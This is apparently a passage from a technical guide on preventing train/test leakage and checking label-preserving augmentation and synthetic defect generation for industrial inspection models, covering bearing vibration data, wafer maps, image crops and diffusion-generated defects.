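Without unit numbers, engineers have to look for similar images. They can do this by comparing perceptual hashes, which are short codes that change little when someone resizes or brightens a picture. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) describes how engineers took a frame every four to ten seconds from a robot's video, though the robot often barely moved between frames. Removing training images that resembled test images reduced the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922. The engineers could have kept far more images if they had put each pipe's whole video on one side of the split.

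Perceptual hashes work poorly on a production line, where good parts are supposed to look alike. Lobandi and colleagues tried an early grouping method that merged 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into one group. Hashes can also miss matches. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described recordings of the same place driven in opposite directions, which share content but few pixels. Photographs of the front and back of one housing pose the same difficulty. Grouping images by part number solves both problems, though hashes remain useful for finding copies stored under two numbers. Near-identical copies matter too, since *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise them.

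Sometimes related parts also need to stay on the same side of the split. Parts stamped from one steel coil can share a rolling mark or a slightly dull surface, so all of them should go on one side if the model has to work on later coils. Semiconductor wafers are also grouped, because factories make them in lots of about 25. Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, found that the split supplied with a large public set of wafer maps (charts of the working and failed chips on each wafer) kept each lot on one side but still had 92 identical maps on both sides. Tolani therefore merged any lots that shared a map, which gave 7,952 groups for 25,513 wafers.

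In process data, such as temperatures and pressures, neighbouring readings pose the same problem as sibling photographs. A tank's temperature changes little from one second to the next, so a random split, like the one in a water-treatment study discussed later, puts nearly identical readings on both sides. Engineers should split the data into contiguous blocks of time, for example January to April for training and May for testing. If the inputs include a 24-hour average, they should drop at least one day between the blocks, because the first averages in May would otherwise include readings from April. A pump failure that runs from 30 April to 2 May should go entirely on one side.

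A split by time leaves the same machines in both the training and test sets. That is acceptable if the model will continue to monitor those machines, but the test result is weak evidence of how well the model will perform on a new one.

### When there is only one healthy unit

The CWRU data contain many damaged bearings but only one healthy pair, one at each end of the motor. Splitting the recordings of this pair by load puts the same healthy bearings on both sides of the split.

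Rosa and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate yes-or-no detector for each type of damage. The detector for inner-ring damage can use recordings of outer-ring and ball damage as its negative examples. It therefore doesn't need recordings of the healthy pair for training, and those recordings can all go into the test set.

This left a smaller leak. Whenever the bearing at one end of the motor was damaged, the sensor at the other end recorded a healthy bearing, which was the same one each time, according to Vieira and colleagues. They therefore trained on healthy recordings from one end of the motor and tested on those from the other, then swapped the ends. They also left out recordings in which both bearings were healthy, because vibration from one end might have reached the sensor at the other.

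Rosa's method does not work for an anomaly detector, because the detector learns only from normal data. The best solution is to record a second healthy unit, which is usually much easier to find than a second worn one. The example plant already has one, since a fitter replaced motor 7's bearing on 12 March. Recordings from the old bearing's healthy period can go into training and those from the new bearing into the test, although both come from the same motor. If there is only one healthy unit, engineers can train on an earlier block of time and test on a later one, but the false-alarm rate they measure then applies only to that unit.

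## Checking that altered signals and images keep a true label

After a clean split, software can augment the training set. Each altered copy keeps the label of its original, so a copy of an image of a scratched housing is labeled NOK however the software has changed it. The label stays true only if the transformation changes nothing that the label depends on. For example, the software can change the brightness as long as the scratch remains visible, because lighting doesn't affect whether the housing is scratched.

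Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, put this condition in a form that covers both images and time series. Let f*(x) be the true label of sample x, and T_α(x) the copy that transformation T makes at strength α. The transformation preserves the label if

f*(T_α(x)) = f*(x)

for every strength α that the software may choose. If some copies break this rule and the model is flexible enough to fit every training label anyway, the model must be wrong about those copies. Making more copies does not help, because they repeat the same error.

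Engineers in a factory have no formula for f*, so they have to rely on what they know about the part or machine. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Rotating Machinery Intelligent Diagnosis* (2020), a benchmark on seven public data sets, describes producing correctly labelled copies as the key challenge of augmentation and reports that such copies are difficult to verify. A copy with a true label is not necessarily useful. According to *VeV* (2026), which deals with vibration data, the transformation should also match the variation expected in use. For example, if a fixture holds every housing the same way up, an upside-down photograph may have a correct label but shows something that never occurs on the line.

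### Common changes to signals

Added noise imitates a poorer sensor or a louder factory hall, but it makes the label false when the fault is faint or resembles noise. Ilbert, Hoang and Zhang (2024), in *Data Augmentation for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, cite a medical case in which noise added to recordings of Parkinson's patients could be mistaken for the involuntary movements that the model had to detect. In a motor recording, noise can hide the weak impacts of early bearing wear, so that the recording looks healthy but is still labelled faulty.

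Amplitude scaling multiplies the whole signal by a factor. *UniFault* (2025), a model for diagnosing bearings, scales each channel and adds noise to imitate differences in sensor calibration. This is reasonable if the label names the type of fault. But if an engineer graded the wear as mild or severe from the vibration level, doubling that level makes the grade wrong.

Window cutting can remove all evidence of a fault. The bearing in the next example produces 108 impacts a second, or one every 9.3 milliseconds. The example plant's 80-millisecond windows each contain eight or nine impacts, but a window of 200 readings lasts 7.8 milliseconds and may contain none.

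Channel mixing swaps or blends signals from different sensors. Suppose a motor has an accelerometer at each end and the label is "drive-end bearing faulty". If software swaps the two channels, the fault appears to be at the other end, so the label is wrong.

Some engineers turn vibration signals into images and then apply image transformations to them. In *Ensemble Augmentation for Deep Neural Networks Using 1-D Time Series Vibration Data*, Faysal, Ngui and Lim (2021) used scalograms, which show a signal's energy by time and frequency. Flipping a scalogram top to bottom swaps high and low frequencies, and shifting it upwards changes every frequency in it. As they added more altered copies, accuracy eventually fell with the image transformations but not with their own method, which averages many noisy versions of the signal. They had an interest in that result, and some of their settings were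 extreme, such as shifts of up to half the image.

### A bearing recording played 1.5 times faster

Time stretching is common in published work on vibration. *Unsupervised Multi-Attention Meta Transformer for Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2025) stretches and compresses parts of a recording on the assumption that this does not change the fault's characteristics. *FaultFormer* (Zhou and Barati Farimani, 2023) crops vibration windows and resizes the remaining piece. Resizing half a window to full length halves every frequency in it, and frequency is often what identifies a bearing fault.

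In a typical ball bearing, the outer ring stands still, the inner ring turns with the shaft, and a cage keeps the balls apart as they roll between the rings. Let n be the number of balls, d their diameter, D the diameter of the circle through their centres, φ the contact angle and f_r the number of shaft turns per second. If the balls roll without slipping, the cage makes (f_r/2)(1 − (d/D) cos φ) turns per second. A pit in the outer ring causes an impact each time a ball passes, so the impacts come at n times the cage's speed:

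f_outer = (n/2) f_r (1 − (d/D) cos φ).

A pit in the inner ring moves with the shaft. It meets the balls at n times the difference between the shaft's speed and the cage's:

f_inner = (n/2) f_r (1 + (d/D) cos φ).

*Learning to Hear Broken Motors* (2025), which uses fault signatures to guide augmentation, gives both formulas. For a bearing with 9 balls, d/D = 0.2, a contact angle of zero and a 30 Hz shaft,

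f_outer = 4.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 108 Hz and f_inner = 4.5 × 30 × 1.2 = 162 Hz.

Playing an outer-race recording 1.5 times faster in software raises every frequency by half, so the fault frequency moves from 108 to 162 Hz. If the sample record still gives a shaft speed of 30 Hz, the model learns an inner-race signature under an outer-race label.

Real bearings come close to these numbers. For the SKF 6205 bearing in the CWRU data, *From Noise to Prognosis* (2026) gives 3.585 outer-race and 5.415 inner-race impacts per shaft turn, a ratio of 1.51. At a shaft speed of 30 Hz, the faster playback would put the outer-race line about 1 Hz from the inner-race line. A 0.08-second window could not separate them, because it can only separate frequencies that are at least roughly 12.5 Hz apart.

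A model might still tell a stretched outer-race recording from a real inner-race fault. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) explains that an inner-race pit moves in and out of the loaded part of the bearing on each turn, so its impacts grow and fade at shaft speed. A stretched outer-race recording normally lacks this pattern. But the plant's windows cover only 2.4 turns of the shaft, which gives a model little of the pattern to recognise, and a model that has to depend on it has lost the clearer sign of which fault is present.

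Changing the shaft speed in the record from 30 to 45 Hz makes the label true again, because the impact rate has also risen, from 108 to 162 Hz, and the ratio is still 3.6 impacts per turn. The copy still differs from a real recording of a motor at 45 Hz. Each impact makes the surrounding structure ring at a frequency that doesn't depend on shaft speed, but faster playback raises that frequency too, for example from 3,000 to 4,500 Hz. It is safer to stretch recordings only within the motor's real speed range and to update the speed each time.

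In *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*, Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026) show how much can depend on the position of these lines. They trained a network that works on frequencies with recordings made at a shaft speed of 25 Hz, then tested it on other bearings at 15 Hz. It recognised only 3% of the outer-race windows and 4% of the inner-race windows, and classified almost everything as healthy. When they resampled the signals by shaft angle instead of time (order tracking), which keeps each fault line in the same place at any speed, accuracy over the three classes rose from 36% to 61%. A convolutional network stayed near chance with either input, so not every model uses the lines in this way.

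High test scores do not show that stretching is harmless. In one of Zhou and Barati Farimani's experiments on the CWRU data, accuracy rose from 62.7% without augmentation to 99.8% when each sample had a 90% chance of being augmented. But the test windows came from bearings that were also in training, and this leakage could have hidden any harm from the wrong frequencies.

### Common changes to images

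| Transformation | Label stays true | Label becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Scratch on a symmetrical plate | Good assembly now has its clip on the wrong side |
| Rotation | Dent in a round cap | Good circuit board now seems to have a capacitor fitted backwards |
| Crop | The whole defect remains in the picture | The defect lies outside the crop |
| Colour change | Deep scratch on a painted panel | Good ground shaft turns brown, like one burnt in grinding |
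| Blur | Dent 40 pixels wide | Crack 2 pixels wide disappears |
| Mixing two images | Two good parts in the same position | The mixed label does not match the visible defect |

Mixing methods usually change the label too. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label by area. If a quarter of the new picture comes from a scratched housing and the rest from a good one, the label becomes 25% defective. But a small scratch is either inside the rectangle or not, so the correct label is either defective or good. Mixing can also help defend against poisoning, which a later section covers.

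Cropping can produce far more false labels than engineers might expect. Take a square image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a small defect at (100, 100), measured from the top left corner. A random 500-pixel crop can start anywhere from 0 to 500 in each direction, but it contains the defect only if it starts at 100 or less in both. The probability is

(100/500)² = 0.04.

Of the crops labelled defective, 96% show no defect, but a defect in the centre of the image would appear in every crop. If defects are spread evenly over the image, a 500-pixel crop contains a given defect 25% of the time on average.

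| Side of the crop | Share of crops containing the defect at (100, 100) |
|---|---|
| 900 pixels | 100% |
| 800 pixels | 25% |
| 700 pixels | 11% |
| 500 pixels | 4% |

Training recipes for general image recognition often use smaller crops than this. A common default uses randomly chosen crops that cover 8% to 100% of the image area. If the crops are square, about 65% of them would miss the defect at (100, 100).

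If every defect lay at that spot and the training set had equal numbers of OK and NOK photographs, then for every 100 of the 500-pixel crops labeled OK, another 96 would show sound metal but be labeled NOK. The best-fitting model would give sound metal a 49% probability of being defective. Crops that contain the defect would still score higher, but small variations in sound metal could set off false alarms. An engineer might respond by raising the threshold, and the faintest defects would then pass as good.

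To prevent this, an inspector can mark the position of each defect once, and software can redraw any crop that leaves the defect out. Software should relabel such a crop as OK only if the inspector has marked every defect on the part.

### Process data with several channels

In a chemical plant or waterworks, the label often depends on how several channels relate to each other. Suppose the flow through a control valve in cubic metres per hour follows

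Q = 0.5 × u × √Δp,

where u is the valve opening in percent and Δp the pressure drop in bar. At 40% open and 1 bar, the flow is 20. If software multiplies the flow by 1.2 and the valve position by 0.9, the copy shows a flow of 24 through a valve that is 36% open, where the formula gives 18. On the real line, such a mismatch could mean a worn valve or a faulty position sensor. In an anomaly detector's normal pool, such a copy is contamination.

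Shifting the channels separately in time causes a similar error. If the flow normally responds two seconds after the valve moves, shifting the flow channel five seconds earlier makes the flow appear to respond before the valve moves.

Altering all the channels together is safer but does not always work. SMOTE, the blending method mentioned earlier, might combine a normal state at 20% open and 4 bar (flow 20) with one at 80% open and 1 bar (flow 40). The midpoint is 50% open and 2.5 bar with a flow of 30, but the formula gives a flow of 39.5, so the blend of two normal states looks like a partly blocked pipe. Ilbert and colleagues describe methods that preserve the covariance between channels (how strongly they rise and fall together). Covariance does not capture a curved relation like this one, so the copies still need a check against the formula.

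### Better on average, worse for some classes

A transformation can raise a model's average accuracy while making it worse at recognising particular classes. Balestriero and colleagues trained a standard network on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with increasingly strong random cropping. They averaged the results of 20 models at each strength. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". Tests on already trained networks suggested that this happens because classes tolerate different amounts of cropping. Some remained recognisable when only 8% of the picture was left, while accuracy on others began to fall when about 50% was left.

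False labels cannot explain all of the harm. Weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and does not alter the images, also helped some classes and hurt others. The damage can carry over to new tasks. When Balestriero and colleagues reused their ImageNet models to identify plants and animals, cropping in the original training cut accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. A factory that starts from a pretrained model can therefore inherit a weakness that its own augmentation settings did not cause.

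Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that the earlier figures overstate the problem, because many ImageNet pictures have more than one defensible label. When the researchers counted any of these as correct, the average accuracy loss on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the loss for "barn spider" disappeared. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points. In some cases, cropping had made one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, and a model trained to label that crop "car" then gives pictures of wheels the same label.

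The remedy is to crop the car images less and leave the cropping of the wheel images unchanged. Balestriero and colleagues had tried switching off cropping for the classes that suffered, without success. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened it for the 50 classes that the model had begun to assign more often to images of other classes. Accuracy on the harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. In a factory, tight crops of NOK photographs look like good parts, so those are the crops to correct. However, if OK and NOK photographs are cropped to different sizes, the model can learn to infer the label from the magnification.

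Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found even larger differences in small pictures of clothing. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10% of the width and height, and was near zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals was still rising when crops removed 10% and peaked when they removed 36%, so no single crop strength suited both.

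Comparisons of augmentation methods on sensor data mostly report averages. The 2020 machinery benchmark found that augmentation helped on difficult data sets and could slightly reduce accuracy on easy ones, but it measured only overall accuracy. Ilbert and colleagues improved accuracy on 10 of 13 multichannel data sets, but no single method accounted for the gains. Gao, Liu and Li (2023) tested nearly 20 methods on 15 data sets in *Data Augmentation for Time-Series Classification* and also found that the benefit depended on the data.

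Random permutation, which cuts a series into pieces and shuffles them, was one of the methods that helped most in their tests. Iglesias, Talavera and colleagues (2022), in *Data Augmentation techniques in time series domain*, had warned that rearranging a series destroys its trend. These findings can both be right, because shuffling does little harm if the label depends on a short pattern that fits inside one piece, but it would ruin a recording of a bearing that slowly overheats. The class-level evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects, so the size of the effect for industrial faults is still unclear, and each plant has to measure it.

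### Testing each transformation

Expert review is the quickest test for images. For each transformation, engineers can take 60 copies made at the strongest setting, mix them with unaltered photographs and ask an inspector to label them all without seeing the stored labels. The unaltered photographs show how often the inspector disagrees with the stored labels when nothing has been changed. Reviewing even ten crops would almost certainly expose the 96% error above. If all 60 copies have correct labels, up to 5% of all copies made this way could still have false ones, at 95% confidence. The inspector should also review copies from the complete augmentation program, because a crack that stays visible after darkening or blurring alone may be hidden when both are applied.

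This works less well for sensor data because, as Ilbert and colleagues point out, people can rarely tell from a raw trace whether its label still holds. A program can instead measure physical quantities before and after the change. For a bearing, it can filter the recording around the frequency at which the structure rings, track how the strength of the ringing varies, and compute the spectrum of that variation. This envelope spectrum shows how often the impacts occur. The program then compares the spectrum's peak with the frequency calculated from the formula and the recorded shaft speed.

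*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check a model's diagnoses. For the Paderborn bearings, the expected values are 76.32 Hz for an outer-race fault and 123.68 Hz for an inner-race fault. A plant can make the same comparison on altered copies before training. It should use the full ten-second recording where possible, because that can separate frequencies about 0.1 Hz apart. In healthy recordings, the program should check that no line has appeared at a fault frequency. The check cannot detect a false label if someone entered the wrong shaft speed.

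For images, software can apply the same changes to the inspector's outline of the defect as to the picture, then measure the defect's remaining area and its contrast with the surrounding metal. This check also catches losses from ordinary resizing. A crack 2 pixels wide in a 1,000-pixel image becomes less than half a pixel wide when the image is reduced to 224 pixels, a common input size. For process data, the program can compare how far each copy departs from the valve formula with how far real normal data departs from it.

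The remaining test is to train the model with and without each transformation and compare the miss rate for every defect type, as well as the false-alarm rate. Suppose a test set has 900 scratches and 100 stains, and the model misses 10% of each. When colour changes are added to the training data, it misses 6% of the scratches and 30% of the stains. The total number of missed defects falls from 100 to 84, even though the number of missed stains rises from 10 to 30.

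A plant with six transformations could train one model with all of them and six more that each leave one out. Training each model with five different random seeds would take 35 runs. If a transformation seems harmful, Angelakis and Rass recommend raising its strength in steps and recording accuracy for each class. They used coarser steps and fewer repeats than the original method, so they needed 112 models instead of 1,860.

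Rare defects limit what these comparisons can show. Suppose a model trained without a transformation misses two of 40 cracked parts, and a model trained with it misses six. The miss rate has tripled, but if the two models differ only on the four additional misses, chance alone would make all four differences favor the same model one time in eight. The plant should then test more cracked parts, or use a milder setting until it has them.

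## Checking computer-generated defects before they are used

Mirroring or darkening a photograph can only vary a defect that a plant has already found. A plant with only ten pictures of cracks may therefore add synthetic defects to pictures of good parts. It labels the resulting images NOK although no inspector examined a cracked part, so the accuracy of the label depends on how closely the synthetic defect resembles a real one.

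### Four ways to make a defect

The simplest method reuses the product's own surface. *CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) cuts a small rectangle from a photograph of a good part, sometimes rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it back at a random place. A long, thin rectangle imitates a scratch. The method needs no examples of real defects, and the software can record exactly which pixels it changed.

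Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, blend in a foreign texture instead. They cut irregular blobs out of a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise to get a mask M, which is 1 inside the blobs and 0 elsewhere. They then mix an unrelated texture picture A into the good photograph I at opacity β:

I_new = (1 − M) · I + M · [(1 − β) · I + β · A].

The software picks β, the weight given to the texture when it is blended into the photograph, at random between 0.1 and 1. At 0.1, a texture pixel 50 grey levels darker than the metal darkens the photograph by only 5 levels. Camera noise may hide that change, but the mask still marks the spot as defective. *DSR* (Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj, 2022), which describes a later method that swaps features inside a network instead of pixels, excludes the 5% of replacements most similar to the original because such faint changes would train the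 detector to raise false alarms.

Rendering uses a three-dimensional model of the part to simulate the lamp, the camera and the surface. It gives exact masks and full control over the lighting. But a thousand renderings under one assumed lamp all rely on the same assumption, and Tao and Choi (2026), in *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real*, warn against confusing the number of images with coverage.

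A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Engineers usually take one already trained on general images, fine-tune it on a few photographs of real defects, and use it to add new defects to a masked area of a photograph of a defect-free part. The method in *Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (Güğül, Levi and Acar, 2026) needs three to five defect pictures and about 16 hours on a workstation graphics card. A downloaded generator can be poisoned, which the section on deliberate poisoning covers.

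### When the detector learns the generator

Suppose an engineer trains a supervised detector on 500 good photographs and 500 copies with a pasted scratch. Every copy contains both a scratch and a seam where the pasted patch ends, while the good photographs contain neither. The detector can therefore separate the two groups equally well by finding seams or scratches, and seams may be easier to learn because they all look alike. A detector that relies on seams would look perfect on a test set of pasted scratches, but it could pass real scratches as good because they have no seam.

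Each method of generating defects leaves different artefacts. *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025) describes abrupt borders from CutPaste, interpolation artefacts from blending methods that soften those borders, and DRÆM textures that don't resemble any industrial defect. When Güğül and colleagues left out their final correction step, their diffusion model produced colour shifts and visible seams. Many diffusion models also compress and rebuild the whole picture, which can soften the grain of the metal even far from the defect. If only the NOK pictures have been through the model, this softer grain predicts the NOK label.

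Training on synthetic defects can transfer badly to real ones. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, trained a classifier on pictures of defect-free reusable transport containers and on synthetic defects, then tested it on real defects. It reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.88 when the training data included 10% of the real defects. The same approach reached 0.995 without any real defects on the surface textures in MVTec AD, a public benchmark for inspection, so plant staff who relied on the benchmark would have expected almost no errors.

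They also measured how far the synthetic defects were from the real ones. A pretrained network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. Let d_real be the average difference in features between defective and good containers, and d_syn the average change when software adds a synthetic defect. The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖).

An angle of 0° means that synthetic and real defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means that the two changes are unrelated. The angle was 42° for the benchmark textures and 73° for the containers. Since cos 73° is 0.29, less than a third of the average synthetic change for containers was in the direction of the real one. Two halves of the real container defects were only 23° apart, so chance variation explains little of the 73° angle. The angle does not show whether seams, textures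 or shapes caused the mismatch.

Crude synthetic defects work much better for training anomaly detectors than for training ordinary classifiers. Three detectors that make their own Perlin-noise defects from good pictures reached 0.87 to 0.90 on the same containers, while the classifier trained on similar noise defects reached 0.65. DRÆM, one of the three, learns to repair a damaged picture and then compares the picture with the repaired version, so its training defects only have to differ from normal. When Zavrtanik and colleagues trained two ordinary supervised detectors on their simulated defects, the detectors reached 0.907 and 0.928 on MVTec AD, against 0.980 for DRÆM. Li and colleagues' pasted patches hardly resemble real defects either, but their detector reached 0.952 because they used the patches only to learn useful features and then modelled the good parts alone.

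For a supervised detector, engineers can weaken the shortcut by putting the same editing traces into pictures of good parts. If they paste scratches, they should also paste patches of sound metal in the same way and label the result OK. If they use a diffusion model, they can have it repaint an area as sound metal, and an inspector can confirm that the area looks sound. The seam from pasting or the soft grain from the diffusion model then appears under both labels and no longer predicts either.

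### Copies of a few originals

A generator tuned on very few pictures may reproduce them. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (2026) gives examples from models tuned for 50,000 steps on public photographs. With 100 training images, all the displayed samples from one collection and many from another were near-copies of training images. None of the samples displayed for a setting with 20,000 images were near-copies. Factories usually tune for fewer steps, which lowers the risk, but they have far fewer than 100 originals of most defects, which raises it.

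Generated pictures that copy real ones make a training set look more varied than it is. They do more harm if the originals are also in the test set, and one recent study leaves that possibility open. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) studied printing defects on the chassis of Philips shavers. They tuned a diffusion model on 50 real pictures (10 of fingerprints, 30 of interrupted prints and 10 of smudges) and generated 500 pictures of each type. They then trained classifiers to name the type of defect, using 10 or 15 real pictures per class and generated pictures for the rest. The test set had 24 real pictures, eight per class.

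One classifier was a Bayesian network, which varies some of its parameters at random so that repeated runs on one picture show how uncertain it is. Its results on the three classes were:

| Training pictures per class | Correct out of 24 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 0.667 | 0.237 |
| 100 | 18 | 0.750 | 0.092 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.833 | 0.245 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual share of correct answers. As the training set grew, this error fell by more than half and then returned to about its first value. The largest set therefore gave the most accurate model, but a plant could not trust that model's confidence. This matters because the planned inspection station sends parts to a person when the model is uncertain. The whole accuracy gain is four more pictures classified correctly, and a later section shows how little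 can be concluded from a 24-picture test. A second classifier, an ensemble of five networks, did not improve between 100 and 500 pictures per class.

Every training run in the study used generated pictures, with 35 to 40 per class in the smallest training set. The results therefore cannot show whether training with generated pictures works better than training on the 35 real pictures alone.

The generator may also have been trained on some of the test pictures. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues describe the test set as the remaining real pictures, but do not say whether the generator was trained on them. For fingerprints and smudges, the generator and the classifier were each trained on ten real pictures, quite possibly the same ten. For interrupted prints, the generator was trained on 30 and the classifier on only 15. At least 15 of the generator's pictures were therefore not used to train the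 classifier, and all eight interrupted-print test pictures could have come from these.

If they did, and the generator drew equally on all its originals, about 133 of its 500 interrupted prints (8/30) would derive from test pictures. The classifier could then get a test picture right by recognising a print it had seen a copy of in training. This is the leakage described earlier, with information from the test set reaching the training set through the generator.

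The published scores make the question of leakage more pressing. With 50 pictures per class, the Bayesian model had a precision of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.556, both averaged over the classes. With 16 of 24 correct, those values are possible only if it got two classes entirely right and assigned all eight pictures of the third to one other class. Every later gain therefore came from the class it had missed. The model never confused fingerprints with smudges when those were the only two classes, so the missed class was probably either interrupted print or one that the model mistook for it. If it was interrupted print, all the improvement came from the class where leakage is most plausible. Nothing proves that leakage occurred, but a list of the files used at each step would show whether it did.

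Güğül and colleagues tuned their generator on four pictures of scratches and tested on 129 others. The table shows the results at one fixed threshold and the average precision, which summarises how well a detector finds defects without false alarms across all thresholds.

| Training pictures | Average precision | Scratches found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four real, duplicated | 78.8% | 50.4% | 98.6% |
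| 150 synthetic | 81.2% | 45.7% | 98.5% |
| Both | 83.3% | 64.3% | 93.3% |

The combination helped, but the detector still missed more than a third of the scratches. An independent test with a second defect type would be useful, because all three authors work for Relimetrics, an inspection company, and they counted a predicted box as correct if it overlapped the marked box by just 1%.

### How much real data synthetic defects can replace

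Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) varied the mix of real and synthetic data more systematically in *SynSur*. They tuned a diffusion model on 100 real pictures of pits in ball screw drives, generated 1,000 candidates and kept 420. They trained three detectors that draw a box around each defect, and repeated part of the experiment with scratches on phone screens. In the table, 100% means as many pictures as the full real training set. Average precision is stricter here because it also rewards accurately placed boxes.

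| Real / synthetic | Pits, YOLOv26 | Pits, LW-DETR | Pits, YOLOX | Scratches, YOLOv26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.595 | 0.953 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.583 | 0.936 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.568 | 0.913 |
| 25% / 75% | 0.602 | 0.611 | 0.536 | 0.872 |
| 0% / 100% | 0.393 | 0.456 | 0.294 | 0.500 |
| 100% / 100% | 0.659 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.908 |
| 100% / 200% | 0.646 | 0.663 | 0.588 | 0.934 |

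Synthetic images alone were a poor substitute for real ones in every column. Adding them to the full real set slightly helped two of the three detectors on pits but did not help on scratches. YOLOv26 scored highest, at 0.667, with the 100%/100% mix and half as much training. That is 0.015 above its real-only score, with a standard deviation of 0.006 over three runs. YOLOX gained 0.011, less than the 0.020 by which its real-only runs varied.

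Kühn and colleagues conclude that synthetic data help most when real data are scarce. This is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate the effect. They trained YOLOv26 on a quarter of the real pictures plus synthetic ones, and it scored 0.602, but they did not train it on that quarter alone for comparison.

Kühn and colleagues also show how masks can be inaccurate. They used a segmentation program to outline each generated pit automatically. On the thin, faint phone scratches, the program's outlines were often displaced, blurred or far too large, so the researchers used the area they had told the generator to fill as the mask instead, although the scratch sometimes occupied only part of it. These loose masks may have contributed to the lower scores on phone screens, since average precision penalises badly placed boxes.

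### Backgrounds that are too clean, and defects that are missing

Software that draws artificial scratches usually draws them on clean metal. Real parts carry water stains, fingerprints and dust, and a detector that has never seen them may reject good parts. In *Sequential PatchCore*, Mao, Fulir and colleagues (2025) tested this on aluminium plates. They rendered 80 clean surfaces, then the same surfaces with water stains, so that only the stains differed. They used each set to teach an anomaly detector what normal surfaces look like, then tested it on photographs of real plates.

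| Normal pool | Stains flagged | Scratches found | Dents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, clean | 75.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| Rendered, clean | 52.5% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Rendered, with stains | 37.9% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| Rendered clean, then real | 66.5% | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| Rendered with stains, then real | 51.6% | 93.3% | 93.2% |

Adding stains cut the share of stains that the detector flagged from 52.5% to 37.9%. It also doubled the share of scratches and dents that the detector missed, to 5.0% and 3.0% respectively. Mao and colleagues suggest that stains look like defects, especially dents, so a detector that ignores stains also misses some damage. The scoring was lenient, because one flagged pixel on a defect counted as finding it.

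The real normal pool also contained only clean plates, and the detector trained on it flagged three quarters of the stains. Photographs taken on a freshly cleaned line can therefore cause the same problem as renderings. For a supervised detector, engineers should add stains to both OK and NOK pictures, because if stains appeared only on good parts, the detector could learn that a stained part is always good.

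A generator also leaves out any type of defect missing from both its examples and its programming. The shaver study lists a fourth defect, a misplaced print, but generated no pictures of it. Missing parts are another common gap. Zavrtanik and colleagues found that DRÆM had trouble with transistors whose leads had been cut, since the picture shows ordinary background where the lead should be. Software that only adds textures never produces examples of missing parts. Before generating anything, engineers should compare the planned defect types with the plant's complaint and scrap records.

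### Accepting or rejecting a synthetic set

Before anyone tunes the generator, engineers set aside real defects for the test, splitting the data by physical unit. They do not use these defects to train or tune the generator, the filter that selects its images, or the detector. The test set should contain no synthetic defects. *Towards High-Resolution Industrial Image Anomaly Detection* (2025), whose own benchmarks use pasted defects, states that such defects retain biases from the way they were produced, even after manual quality control. A separate set of synthetic defects, also kept out of training, is still useful for comparison. If the detector misses 2% of those and 30% of the real ones, it has learned features of the synthetic defects that real defects do not share.

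The next step is to search for near-duplicates with a program that measures the distance between each generated defect and every real one, including those in the test set, using neural network features. The program should compare only the area around the defect, because a shared background can hide differences between defects or make copies hard to spot. No distance limit suits every collection, and the memorisation study used 0.03 for one and 0.1 for another. A plant can flag any generated defect that is closer to a real one than any two different real defects of that type are to each other.

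If a generated picture matches a training picture, it adds little, so engineers can delete it. A match with a test picture is more serious, because the test is invalid if the generator had access to that picture. The plant then has to tune the generator again without it. If the generator had no access, the two defects may just look alike.

Generated pictures can also resemble one another. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) compares the distances among generated pictures with those among real ones. If the generated pictures are much closer together, the generator is repeating a few patterns. Filters can make this worse. Kühn and colleagues kept the candidates most similar to real pits, which removes failed pictures but also favours copies.

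Engineers look for generator traces by training a second classifier to tell real defects from synthetic ones, with different physical units in its training and test data. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference, although it could easily miss one with only 20 real defects. A value near 1 means a difference exists, but doesn't show that the defect detector uses it. Engineers can then cover the defect and repeat the test. If the classifier still succeeds, the backgrounds differ, perhaps because the synthetic images have softer grain or different lighting.

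Pictures of good parts in which the generator has repainted sound metal show whether the detector relies on traces left by the generator. If it rejects 1% of untouched good pictures but 30% of repainted ones that an inspector considers sound, it is reacting to those traces, and the plant should not use it.

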